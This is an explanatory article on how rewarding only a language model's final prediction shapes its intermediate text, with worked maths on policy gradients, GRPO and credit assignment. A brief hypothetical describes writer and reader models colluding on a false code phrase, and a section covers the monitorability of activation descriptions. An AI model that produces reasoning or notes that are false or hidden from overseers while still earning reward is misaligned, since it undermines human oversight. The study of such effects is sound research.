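# Rewarding only the final prediction: what happens to the text a language model writes on the way

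## What does it mean to reward only the final prediction?

Many systems built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce an answer in two stages. First, a model writes some text, such as a chain of reasoning, a summary, a search query, or a note for later. Then the same model, or a second one, makes a prediction with that text as input. Developers often train such a system on a score that depends only on the prediction. This training still changes the intermediate text, because it makes texts that lead to better predictions more likely.

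Suppose a lender wants to know which companies will default on their debts within a year. A language model, the writer, reads a company's annual report x and writes a half-page note z. A second call to a language model, the reader, receives the note and returns a probability of default y. A year later, the lender scores y against what happened, and this score is the reward R. Under one common scoring rule, R is the logarithm of the probability that y gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of 0.8 scores about −0.22 if the company defaults and about −1.61 if it survives. The note isn't scored directly, so omitting a pending lawsuit or inventing one affects R only through y.

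The closest published match is *RASPER* (Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to summarise hospital discharge notes. A second model used the summaries, together with the patient's coded diagnoses, drugs and procedures, to predict whether the patient would be readmitted or which drugs they would receive at the next visit. The summariser's reward was the average of the five lowest prediction errors recorded for that patient during a warm-up period, minus the second model's error with the new summary. A patient with several past visits had several summaries, and all of them received the same reward.

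Reasoning models follow the same pattern. Here x is a mathematics problem, z is the worked steps, y is the final number, and R is 1 if the number matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. In search, z is a query. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how this works in the search system Search-R1. The model writes out its reasoning, issues a query, reads the retrieved passages, and may search again before it answers. The score depends only on how the answer compares with the correct one.

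Memory notes are a third case. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) handles longer documents by feeding them to the model in chunks of 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). After each chunk, the model overwrites a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, and at the end it answers a question from the memory. Each earlier memory update receives the same reward as the answer. The larger trained model answered 80% of questions correctly on documents of 7,000 tokens and 71% on documents of 3.5 million.

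The least familiar case starts and ends with activations, the lists of numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe each activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The reward was the accuracy of the rebuilt activation.

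### How a score trains a model

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, a program draws one token at random from that distribution, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole note is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(z \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and $z_{<t}$ for the tokens already drawn. Each draw is random, so two runs on the same annual report give different notes, and training by reward depends on that variation.

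Supervised fine-tuning, the older way to adjust a finished model, collects examples of good output and raises the probability of each of their tokens. *SAGE* (2026) points out that an example for a search agent is a full record of reasoning, queries and retrieved passages, which is expensive to collect, whereas training on the final answer needs only questions with their answers. For some texts, such as short profiles of users, there is no agreed example to copy. *RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to write such profiles from the films users had watched or the books they had rated. It rewarded a profile when a second model used it to pick the user's next film or book from four options.

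Reinforcement learning is the general name for this second way of training. The model samples an output, a program or a person scores it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. An outcome reward scores only the final prediction, while a process reward scores the intermediate steps, such as each line of a proof. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the usual trade-off between them. Outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever an answer can be checked, but they don't show which step caused a success or failure. Process rewards give denser feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified.

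In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the reward, rather than a learned reward model, which is a second network trained to imitate human judgements of quality. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists the usual checks: an answer checker, a rule-based evaluator, or tests that run the model's code. "Verifiable" describes only the answer. A checker that compares two numbers, for example, does not assess the reasoning written before the answer.

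Most of these systems add a brake. The KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before reinforcement learning. For one company in the default example, the quantity that training tries to raise is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

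The first term is the average reward over the notes the writer might produce. The second is a penalty: the average, over the same notes, of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(z\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x)$, multiplied by a constant β that sets the penalty's strength. If the trained writer is ten times as likely as the reference model to produce a note, that note contributes ln 10, about 2.3, to the average. The penalty keeps the wording near what the reference model would have produced, which for a model trained on human text usually means ordinary prose, but it has no term for whether the notes are true.

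In practice, the reward rarely depends on the prediction alone. Wu and colleagues added a small bonus for short profiles. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025), in which the writer summarises what a student knows, allows a length penalty and required headings, such as a list of misconceptions. These additions shape the form of the text, but the pressure on its content still comes from the prediction.

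### What the reader receives, and who trains with whom

Systems that share this pattern differ in two ways that strongly affect what the text becomes. One is whether the reader also receives x. If the lender's second call receives only the note, all its information about the company comes through the note, an arrangement called a text bottleneck. If the second call also receives the annual report, it can predict directly from the report without using the note, which is a bypass. A reasoning model also has a bypass, because the problem is still in its context when it produces the answer.

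Some setups fall in between, giving the final predictor only part of the original input. The final stage of MemAgent has the question but not the document, and the clinical predictor has the patient's codes but not the doctors' notes. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), a memory agent could consult its own memory bank or the raw text. On one test with 952 questions, it consulted the memory every time and the raw text in 7.8% of runs. So an agent that can bypass its memory does not always do so, though consulting the memory doesn't show that the agent relied on it.

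Whether withholding x reduces accuracy depends on the model that reads the profile. Wu and colleagues found that their second model, whose weights stayed fixed, predicted about 12% better from the trained profile than from the full history, while reading roughly a quarter as much text. A model they fine-tuned directly on the same prediction task reached 94% accuracy without a profile, but it failed completely at every other task they tried. The profile was therefore not necessary for doing well on that one task, but other models could use it for other questions, and a person could read and edit it.

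Most of the difficulty seems to lie in writing the text that the prediction is based on. Berthon and van der Schaar built artificial students whose knowledge they knew exactly. When they gave GPT-4o, an off-the-shelf model, a correct description of each student, it predicted the student's answers with 98% accuracy. Writing such a description from a student's past answers was much harder, and ordinary summaries often missed the student's misconceptions.

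The other difference is whether the writer and the reader share weights or train together. A reader that trains alongside the writer can adapt to the writer's habits, including odd ones, while a frozen reader, whose weights do not change, can rely only on the ordinary word meanings it has already learned.

| Work | Intermediate text | What else the reader receives | The reader while the writer trains |
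|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models in general | Worked steps | The whole problem | Same model |
| Yu and colleagues | Memory note | The question | Same model |
| Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues | Summary of hospital notes | Coded medical record | Second model, also training |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Description of an activation | Nothing | Second model, also training |
| Wu and colleagues | User profile | Four answer options | Second model, frozen |
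| Berthon and van der Schaar | Summary of a student's knowledge | A test question | Second model, frozen |

The evidence on which arrangement predicts better is mixed. In *Learning to Remember*, optimising the memory and the question-answering separately scored 11.2 points below training them together. In *s3*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained only the part that searches, left the answering model frozen, and rewarded the searcher for how much it improved the answers over a plain search with the original question. They objected that in Search-R1, where one model learns both jobs, nobody can tell whether a better score reflects better searching or better answering. Their searcher was trained on 2,400 examples against Search-R1's 170,000, yet it did slightly better on average across six question sets when the same frozen model wrote the answers (58.9% against 57.8% in one comparison).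 These results are probably compatible. The searcher in *s3* was still rewarded according to how well the frozen model answered, and that link may matter more than shared weights do.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1961 Marvin Minsky asked how a program that wins a game after a long series of decisions should divide the credit for the win among them. In 1992 Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, a rule for training a network that makes random choices when the only feedback is a score. Wu and colleagues still used it for their profiles. In 2016 Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola applied the idea to text, with one network that picked phrases out of a review and another that predicted the rating from those phrases. They had ratings to train on but no examples of good phrases. STaR, from 2022, had a language model generate its own reasoning, kept the reasoning that ended in a correct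 answer, and fine-tuned the model on it. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, released in 2024 and 2025, are reasoning models trained at scale with the correctness of final answers as the main signal. By then, a single right-or-wrong score could apply to a very long text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts DeepSeek-R1's average at about 23,000 tokens per problem on a 2025 mathematics competition.

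### Useful, used, readable, true

A system that predicts well has not necessarily produced good text along the way. "Good" can mean at least four things here, and text can be good in one sense without being good in the others.

The text may be useful to the reader, meaning that it contains information that could improve the reader's predictions. A correct answer is only weak evidence that the text is useful. *InfoMem* (2026) points out that several runs of a memory agent can give the same correct answer, and so earn the same reward, while their final memories differ greatly in how well they support it. Likewise, the lender's second call might correctly predict that a company will survive only because most companies do.

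Whether the reader used the text is a separate question from whether the text is good. A reader might ignore an excellent note and predict from the annual report instead, or rely heavily on a bad note and predict worse because of it. We can test whether the reader used the text by altering it and seeing whether the prediction changes. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) did this with the files a coding agent saves for itself, changing them when the agent's context was cleared and only the files remained. The agent's later success depended on what the files contained.

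Text is readable if a person can follow it. A string of private abbreviations could be accurate and useful to the model that reads it without being readable in this sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in their reconstruction objective requires the descriptions to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. Their descriptions stayed readable, which they attribute to training both models on ordinary summaries first and to the KL penalty.

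Rewarding only the final prediction does not ensure that the text is true. A note that gives only the year a company was founded is true but doesn't help the forecast, while a false note can help. For example, if the writer and reader train together, they could come to use the phrase "comfortable liquidity" for companies about to fail, and the forecasts would be excellent. The activation descriptions had a milder form of this problem. They often got the theme right but the details wrong, such as naming a particular king when the passage had mentioned only his dynasty.

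*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how little the reconstruction score penalises such errors, using a proxy for that score. The proxy ranked the true description of an activation above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternatives were fluent descriptions of the same activation with one, two or four claims falsified, it ranked the true description higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The paper's explanation is that reconstruction rewards whatever distinguishes one activation from another, and a description can do that with several of its facts wrong.

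## How does the reward reach text written earlier?

The lender's reward arrives a year after the writer finishes its note, and it depends only on the forecast. Training has to use that one number to adjust each of the writer's weights.

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much a slight change in each weight would change that error. This requires every calculation in the network to respond smoothly to small changes, and drawing a word at random does not. If a tiny change in one weight raises the probability of the word "lawsuit" from 0.300 to 0.301, the same word is still drawn about 999 times out of 1,000. The slope of the drawn word is therefore zero almost everywhere, with sudden jumps in between, so backpropagation cannot carry the reader's error back to the writer's weights. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement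 Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in such cases as a workaround for this obstacle rather than a better objective.

The workaround uses the average reward over all the notes the writer might produce. A small change in the weights can abruptly change which note is sampled, but the probability of each possible note changes smoothly, and so does the average reward.

### The policy gradient

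Leaving the KL penalty aside, the average reward for one company is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,R(y)$$

The writer produces note z with the first probability, the reader produces prediction y with the second, and R(y) is a fixed number for each prediction. Only the two probabilities depend on the weights θ. The gradient, written ∇, is the list of slopes of a quantity with respect to every weight. For any probability p, calculus gives ∇p = p ∇log p. Applying the product rule and then this identity to each factor gives

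$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

The first term trains the writer by making each sampled note more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. The second trains the reader by making each sampled prediction more probable given the note. A program can estimate both terms by averaging over many runs of the system. It doesn't need to differentiate the reward R, so R can come from a court record or a test suite.

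If the reader is frozen, the second term is zero. If the writer and reader are separate trainable models, the first term trains the writer and the second trains the reader. In a reasoning model, both terms change the same weights. If the reader's only input is the text, as in Markovian training, the second probability becomes π(y | z) and the rest of the derivation doesn't change. The lender's reader returns a probability instead of drawing an answer. Its log score changes smoothly with its weights, so the second term becomes the average of ∇R, which ordinary backpropagation can compute. Training the writer still requires the first term.

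Most methods multiply ∇log π(z | x) by the advantage, R − b, instead of R, where b is a baseline such as the average reward. Subtracting b doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible notes add up to 1, which makes the average of ∇log π(z | x) zero. It does reduce the noise in each estimate, often by a lot.

The log probability of a note is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the basic rule gives every token in the note the same multiplier, whether it is part of a decisive fact or just a comma. Other methods divide the credit more finely.

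### Three notes about one company

Suppose the writer can produce only three notes about a company, and the reader is frozen and draws a yes-or-no prediction. The reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The writer stores a number called a logit for each note and converts the logits into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their total. For this arrangement the writer's term reduces to

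$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \ell_i}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logit of note i, $p_i$ its probability, $r_i$ how often it leads to a correct prediction, and $\bar r$ the average success rate. Here that average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.65.

| Note | Probability | Correct predictions | Distance from the average | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 90% | +0.25 | +0.125 |
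| B | 0.3 | 60% | −0.05 | −0.015 |
| C | 0.2 | 10% | −0.55 | −0.110 |

Note B leads to a correct prediction more often than not, but training makes it less likely because its success rate is slightly below the writer's current average. If the probabilities of A and C were swapped, the average would be 0.41 and B's gradient would be +0.057. The same note can therefore become more or less likely, depending on what else the writer tends to produce. After one step that adds the original gradients to the logits, the probabilities are 0.54, 0.28 and 0.17, and the average success rate rises from 0.65 to about 0.68. B is then further below the average, and the gap grows as training continues.

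No term in this sum depends on whether a note is true, so every number in the table would be the same if note A were false and note B true.

In real training, the success rates are unknown, and the gradient has to be estimated from one draw at a time. For B's logit, the true gradient is only −0.015, while the estimate from one sample has a standard deviation of about 0.36 without a baseline and 0.22 with the average as baseline. Even with the baseline, it takes about 220 samples for the typical error to shrink to the size of the true gradient, so B might well gain in any short stretch of training. Large differences, such as the one between A and C, become detectable after far fewer samples.

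### Comparing samples in a group

A baseline has to come from somewhere. The earlier standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward from each point in the text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that this network is expensive, and also hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a score. Its replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for the same question and compares them with each other:

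$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and two attempts end in the correct answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so a false step in a correct attempt gets +1.73 and a sound step in a wrong attempt gets −0.58. GRPO also limits how far a token's probability can move in one update and adds a KL penalty.

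If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from a group is the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by the difference between the average gradient of the correct attempts and that of the wrong ones. The standard deviation is 0.43 when two of the eight attempts are correct and reaches its maximum, 0.5, when four are.

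Unanimous groups are common. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about two-thirds of groups. Bay and Yearick applied the same calculation to recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces such groups with newly sampled ones. This saves effort, but the model still learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

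GRPO's arithmetic may also affect the length of the text. The standard version divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a wrong 1,000-token attempt gets a tenth of the downward push that a token in a wrong 100-token attempt gets. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias may account for some of the steady growth in response length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on its answers. Longer reasoning is therefore weak evidence of more careful reasoning. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation.

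It is less clear how much these choices matter in practice. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several variants on a model with a billion parameters. After 80 training steps, Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard version. On average, that gap is no larger than the difference between the two runs. The model was also small, and a length bias would have had little time to build up in such a short run.

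### The text as a hidden variable

There is a second way to derive this kind of training, and it starts from statistics. A hidden variable (or latent variable) is a quantity that helped to produce the data but that nobody recorded. The lender has old annual reports and knows which companies defaulted, but has no record of the note that would have connected the two. The natural objective is to make the known outcome y* as probable as possible, adding up over all the notes that might have led to it:

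$$\log p(y^*\mid x)=\log\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y^*\mid x,z)$$

In the three-note example, the sum is 0.65, which equals the average reward. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use this equality to show that the two objectives, which differ only by a logarithm, have the same best solution when the reward is 1 for an exact match with the known answer.

STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own successful reasoning, closely matches this description. Suppose the writer produces 1,000 notes. About 500 are A, of which 450 lead to a correct prediction; 300 are B, of which 180 do; and 200 are C, of which 20 do. If the writer learns to match the 650 successful notes exactly, its new probabilities are 450/650, 180/650 and 20/650, or 0.69, 0.28 and 0.03. By Bayes' rule, these are the posterior probabilities, meaning the probability of each note given that the prediction was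 correct.

Subtracting the old probabilities from the posterior ones gives +0.192, −0.023 and −0.169, which are the policy gradients in the table divided by 0.65. The differences are proportional to the gradients whenever only the writer is learning. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) derive in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* that the gradient of the log-likelihood is the average of ∇log p(z | x) over successful notes. So on a single question, keeping the successes changes the writer in the same direction as reinforcing by reward.

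Across many questions the two come apart, because dividing by the success rate gives hard questions more weight. For a question the model answers correctly 1% of the time, the log-likelihood multiplies the plain gradient by 100. GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies it by about 10. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* expresses the relation as a series:

$$\log p=-(1-p)-\tfrac{(1-p)^2}{2}-\tfrac{(1-p)^3}{3}-\dots$$

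The first term is the expected reward minus 1. At p = 0.65 it is −0.35, compared with a true value of −0.43, and at p = 0.01 it is −0.99, compared with −4.61. Expected reward therefore approximates likelihood reasonably well on questions the model usually gets right, but poorly on questions it usually gets wrong.

The paper proposes dividing the summed gradients by the number of successful samples instead of the total number. In tests on two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, this matched or beat GRPO's accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. It also preserved more variety. GRPO reduced the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed, while the new method raised it above the original model's in most of the tests. This suggests that some of the narrowing of intermediate text that people attribute to reinforcement learning comes from how it weights questions.

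STaR has a related weakness. When the model fails a question, it is given the answer and tries to write reasoning that leads there. If that fails too, the question is left out of the round. Phan and colleagues describe this procedure as a biased version of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for hidden variables that alternates between guessing them and refitting the model. Their method, TRICE, stores one piece of reasoning for every question. The model may have seen the answer when it wrote the first one. Each time a question comes up, the model writes new reasoning, which replaces the stored version if it reaches the correct answer. Otherwise, training uses the stored version. Hard questions therefore stay in training, although their stored reasoning may be out of date. At a 1% success rate, replacing it takes 100 attempts on average.

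TRICE also learns from failures. It subtracts β times the gradient for the newly written reasoning, where β is roughly the current success rate. If β is 0.9 and the new reasoning is correct, the update shrinks to a tenth. If the new reasoning is wrong, the update makes the stored reasoning more likely and, with weight 0.9, makes the new reasoning less likely. The subtraction leaves the average update unchanged, and the noise fades as the model approaches perfect accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, TRICE outperformed both STaR and fine-tuning on human-written reasoning.

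Refitting has no natural stopping point. A second round moves the probabilities of the three notes to about 0.79, 0.21 and 0.004, and further rounds push the probability of A towards 1, as reward maximisation does. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, aim for the posterior itself. They keep the original language model fixed as a reference and train a copy to produce each piece of text in proportion to the reference model's joint probability for the text and the known answer. In the example those joint probabilities are 0.45, 0.18 and 0.02, so training would settle at 0.69, 0.28 and 0.03. "Amortising" means doing the search once, in training, so that drawing from the posterior afterwards takes little computation.

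Naming a random integer between 0 and 100 shows the difference between maximising a reward and matching a distribution. Rewarding every valid integer equally doesn't correct a model's existing bias towards some of them. Training the model to match the uniform distribution cut the KL divergence from 3.37 to about 0.0001. On the reasoning tasks, matching a distribution produces varied lines of reasoning, and a program can average their answers. With ten labelled examples, the method beat supervised fine-tuning by 10.9 percentage points at telling subjective statements from objective ones.

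If the reward is the log-probability of the known answer and a KL penalty is added with strength β = 1, the best writer is again exactly the reference model's posterior. This follows from a bound that Tang and colleagues prove, but in practice they set β to 0.001. At that strength, the optimum in the three-note example puts practically all its probability on A, so the penalty slows the narrowing but doesn't stop it at a useful point.

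### Right or wrong, or how probable?

When the correct answer is known, the reward can be the probability that the reader assigns to it, instead of a right-or-wrong score for a sampled answer. The average reward is the same, but it no longer depends on which answer happens to be sampled. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the resulting estimates are never noisier, provided that exactly one string counts as correct. That condition fails fairly often. Tang and colleagues give the example of "pi" and 3.1415926, which a good checker may treat as the same answer, although the probability of one string doesn't include the probability of the other.

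Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward changes more. In the three-note example, the rewards become ln 0.9 = −0.11, ln 0.6 = −0.51 and ln 0.1 = −2.30, with an average of −0.67. The gradients on the logits are then +0.281 for A, +0.047 for B and −0.327 for C. Training now strengthens note B, because C's very low reward pulls the average below B's reward. A is still the best note in the long run, but during training the writer keeps more probability on the mediocre note B and drops the terrible note C faster than it would if the reward were the probability itself.

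*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two small models. The results below are for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the tokens of the correct answer, and 1 is the best possible score.

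| Training | Accuracy, most probable tokens | Accuracy, random draws | Perplexity of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong reward | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability reward | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Log-probability reward | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on answers, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |

All three rewards do about equally well when the model always picks its most probable token. With the log-probability reward, the model spreads some probability over other plausible answers, which makes it less accurate when it samples its tokens but much less confident when it is wrong. A right/wrong reward hardly distinguishes between giving the correct answer a probability of 0.01 and giving it none. That may not matter for a mathematics tutor, but the lender needs to know whether the risk is 2% or 20%, so the log score from the original example is the better choice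 there.

The difference between probability and log-probability rewards is even larger for long answers. If a reader gives each token of a 500-token proof a probability of 0.9, the whole proof has a probability of about 10⁻²³. If better reasoning raised each token's probability to 0.91, the total would still be below 10⁻²⁰, so a probability reward would barely change, while a log-probability reward would rise by about 5.5. *RLPR* (2025) found that a harmless synonym can also sharply change the probability of a whole answer, so it used the average probability per token instead.

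In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' tests, the log-probability reward improved predictions of long answers, but the reasoning nearly vanished. On proofs, the Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9 (formatting alone accounts for 5). Its perplexity was 3.04, the same as that of a model fine-tuned to produce the proofs directly. Before training, the correct answer tended to be less probable after longer reasoning, so shortening the reasoning brought an early gain. A stronger KL penalty, or a penalty on short reasoning, preserved the text but made the predictions worse. An outcome reward can therefore train a model to write almost nothing before its answer if the text doesn't improve the prediction soon enough.

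Tang and colleagues got a more encouraging result on proofs, where their method eventually beat fine-tuning without reasoning. The method replaces the log-probability after one piece of reasoning with the logarithm of the average probability over several, which is closer to the true log-likelihood. But they also trained for roughly ten times as long, with larger batches. On short answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw no strong difference between this method and the simple log-probability. Longer training seems at least as likely as the better formula to explain the result on proofs.

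### Rewarding a thought for what it adds

A log-probability also depends on how easy the answer was to predict in the first place. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward the improvement instead. Their method works on ordinary documents, with no questions or answer checker. The model reads the start of a document, writes a short thought c, and then predicts the next token of the document, $x_t$. The reward is

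$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log \bar p_\phi(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The second part is the no-thought baseline, the log-probability that a more slowly updated copy of the model gives the same token without any thought. If the thought raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the reward is ln 1.5, about +0.41. If it lowers the probability to 0.3, the reward is about −0.29. Averaged over possible next tokens, the reward equals how much the thought reduces prediction error, so people call it information gain.

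After each training step, the baseline's weights move a thousandth of the way towards the current model's. Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose this lag to avoid two problems. A frozen baseline would fall further behind the model and make every thought look useful. An up-to-date baseline would push the difference towards zero and, they argue, encourage degenerate strategies.

In the update they describe, however, the no-thought baseline cancels out because it is the same for every thought in a group. They sample several thoughts at the same point in the document and subtract the group's average reward from each thought's reward. If two thoughts lead to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, their log-probability rewards lie 0.35 above and below the average, whether the no-thought probability was 0.4 or 0.1. Even if both thoughts made the prediction worse, training would strengthen the less harmful one.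 Researchers can use the baseline to see whether thinking helps, but it does not alter which thoughts the model learns to produce.

The method still seems to work. On a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters, it raised the average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, compared with 30.9 for continued ordinary training on the same tokens. After identical further training, the model trained with the method scored 42.5, the original model 39.3, and the model given continued ordinary training 39.9. On a 12-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.8 to 61.3, though the score on one mathematics competition, AMC23, fell from 71 to 57 before the further training. The gains probably come from rewarding thoughts by how well they predict real text, since that is the part of the reward that remains after the subtraction.

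### When writer and reader share weights

RLP applies its updates only at the tokens of the thought. But the same network writes the thought and predicts the next token, so the updates also change its predictions. In a typical reasoning model, the policy gradient's second term trains the answer, which also affects the reasoning because the same weights produce both.

A weight might make a clipped style more likely everywhere in the output. If clipped answers are easier for the checker to read, the reader's term raises this weight. The style then becomes more likely in the reasoning too, even though the reward for the reasoning itself never favoured it. If its probability there was 0.2 and the increase in the weight adds 1 to its logit, the probability rises to 0.40. The KL penalty resists this change, but only in proportion to the penalty's strength, which is often very small.

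Direct evidence for this effect is thin. Kwiatkowski and colleagues considered whether the reasoning vanished because the term that trains the answer overpowered the term that trains the reasoning. To test this, they first trained a model to write the answers after its own reasoning, while blocking all updates at the reasoning tokens. When reinforcement learning followed, the reasoning kept its length, but the predictions were no better than those of a model without reasoning. The reasoning might instead have vanished because the model wasn't used to answering after a stretch of reasoning. The preparation also got the model used to this, so the result fits both explanations.

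Tang and colleagues put a separate multiplier on the answer term. The best values were between 0 and 0.01 for short mathematical answers, while longer answers needed a value of about 1. With longer answers, the weights that produce the reasoning therefore also receive a much stronger training signal for the answer. If the reader has its own weights or is frozen, updates for the answer don't change the writer's weights.

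## How can credit be divided among steps and stages?

Methods such as GRPO give uniform credit, with every token in an attempt receiving the same advantage. Training therefore makes a sound derivation less likely if it ends in an arithmetic slip, and a pointless detour more likely if the answer is still right. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that more than 60% of the first errors in failed attempts at hard mathematics problems came after the 50th step, so uniform credit discourages many correct steps.

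Over enough samples these mistakes cancel. If a step has no effect on the outcome, attempts that contain it succeed as often as attempts that contain an alternative, and the upward and downward pushes average to zero. The defect is noise rather than bias, but the noise builds up with length. Each idle step adds a random push of its own to the update, while the signal from the one step that mattered stays the same size. Zhang gives typical lengths, where a turn is one response from the model together with whatever the environment returns:

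| Task | Tokens per run | Decision points |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 200–800 | 3–10 steps |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 10,000–30,000 or more | 20–100 steps |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 30,000–100,000 | 10–30 turns |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 100,000–500,000 or more | 20–100 turns or more |
| Desktop tasks (OSWorld) | 200,000–1,000,000 | 50–100 turns or more |

No universal multiplier seems to capture how much worse the signal per action is in a long run, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the gradients of different actions correlate. Zhang makes this point after estimating, in an earlier passage, that the signal is roughly 100 times worse in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn one. Zhang also cites some practical evidence of harm from the RAGEN project, whose agents settled into repeating safe actions when the only feedback was the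 final result.

### Credit as a comparison

To do better than uniform credit, we need to say what the credit of a single step is. Zhang defines it as a contrast between two expected rewards from the same starting state s:

$$C(a)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a]-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim q}\big[\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a']\big]$$

Here a is the step the model took and q is a stated distribution of alternatives. Both halves must use the same procedure to finish and score the run.

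A sentence's credit can depend heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose the lender's reader predicts correctly 80% of the time when the note mentions a pending lawsuit and 50% of the time when the note leaves it out. Compared with omission, the sentence has a credit of +0.30. But suppose the writer nearly always mentions the lawsuit at that point, in one wording or another, and its usual next sentence leads to a correct prediction 78% of the time. Compared with that usual sentence, the credit is +0.02. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful for training because the writer has little left to learn there, while the first is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a sentence mattered.

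Zhang proves that if an experimenter restores the same state, takes each of the two actions and finishes both runs in the same way, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the credit. Zhang also proves that logs of text, actions and outcomes may not be enough to tell even whether the credit is positive or negative.

The proof of the second result uses a small example. Suppose an agent has two tools, A and B. The environment is set to heads or tails with equal chance, and the log omits this setting. The agent uses A on heads and B on tails, and it succeeds every time. In one world, B would have failed on heads, while A would also have worked on tails, so A's average success rate is 0.5 higher than B's. In another world, B would also have worked on heads, while A would have failed on tails, so A's average success rate is 0.5 lower. The two worlds produce identical logs,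 so no amount of data of this kind can distinguish them.

Pure reasoning mostly avoids this problem, because the text so far is nearly the whole state and a program can feed it back to the model. Zhang cites work by Matteson (2026) showing that feeding the text back doesn't perfectly recreate the model's internal state and can add some noise. The problem is worse for an agent that browses the web, since pages change and some actions can't be undone.

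### Restarting from the middle

Suppose a program stops a solution just before a certain step, lets the model finish it eight times and gets three correct answers. It then does the same just after the step and gets six. The estimated credit is 0.75 − 0.375 = +0.375. The alternative is the model's own usual next step, because each of the first eight restarts draws a new one. The standard error is

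$$\sqrt{\frac{0.375\times0.625}{8}+\frac{0.75\times0.25}{8}}\approx0.23$$

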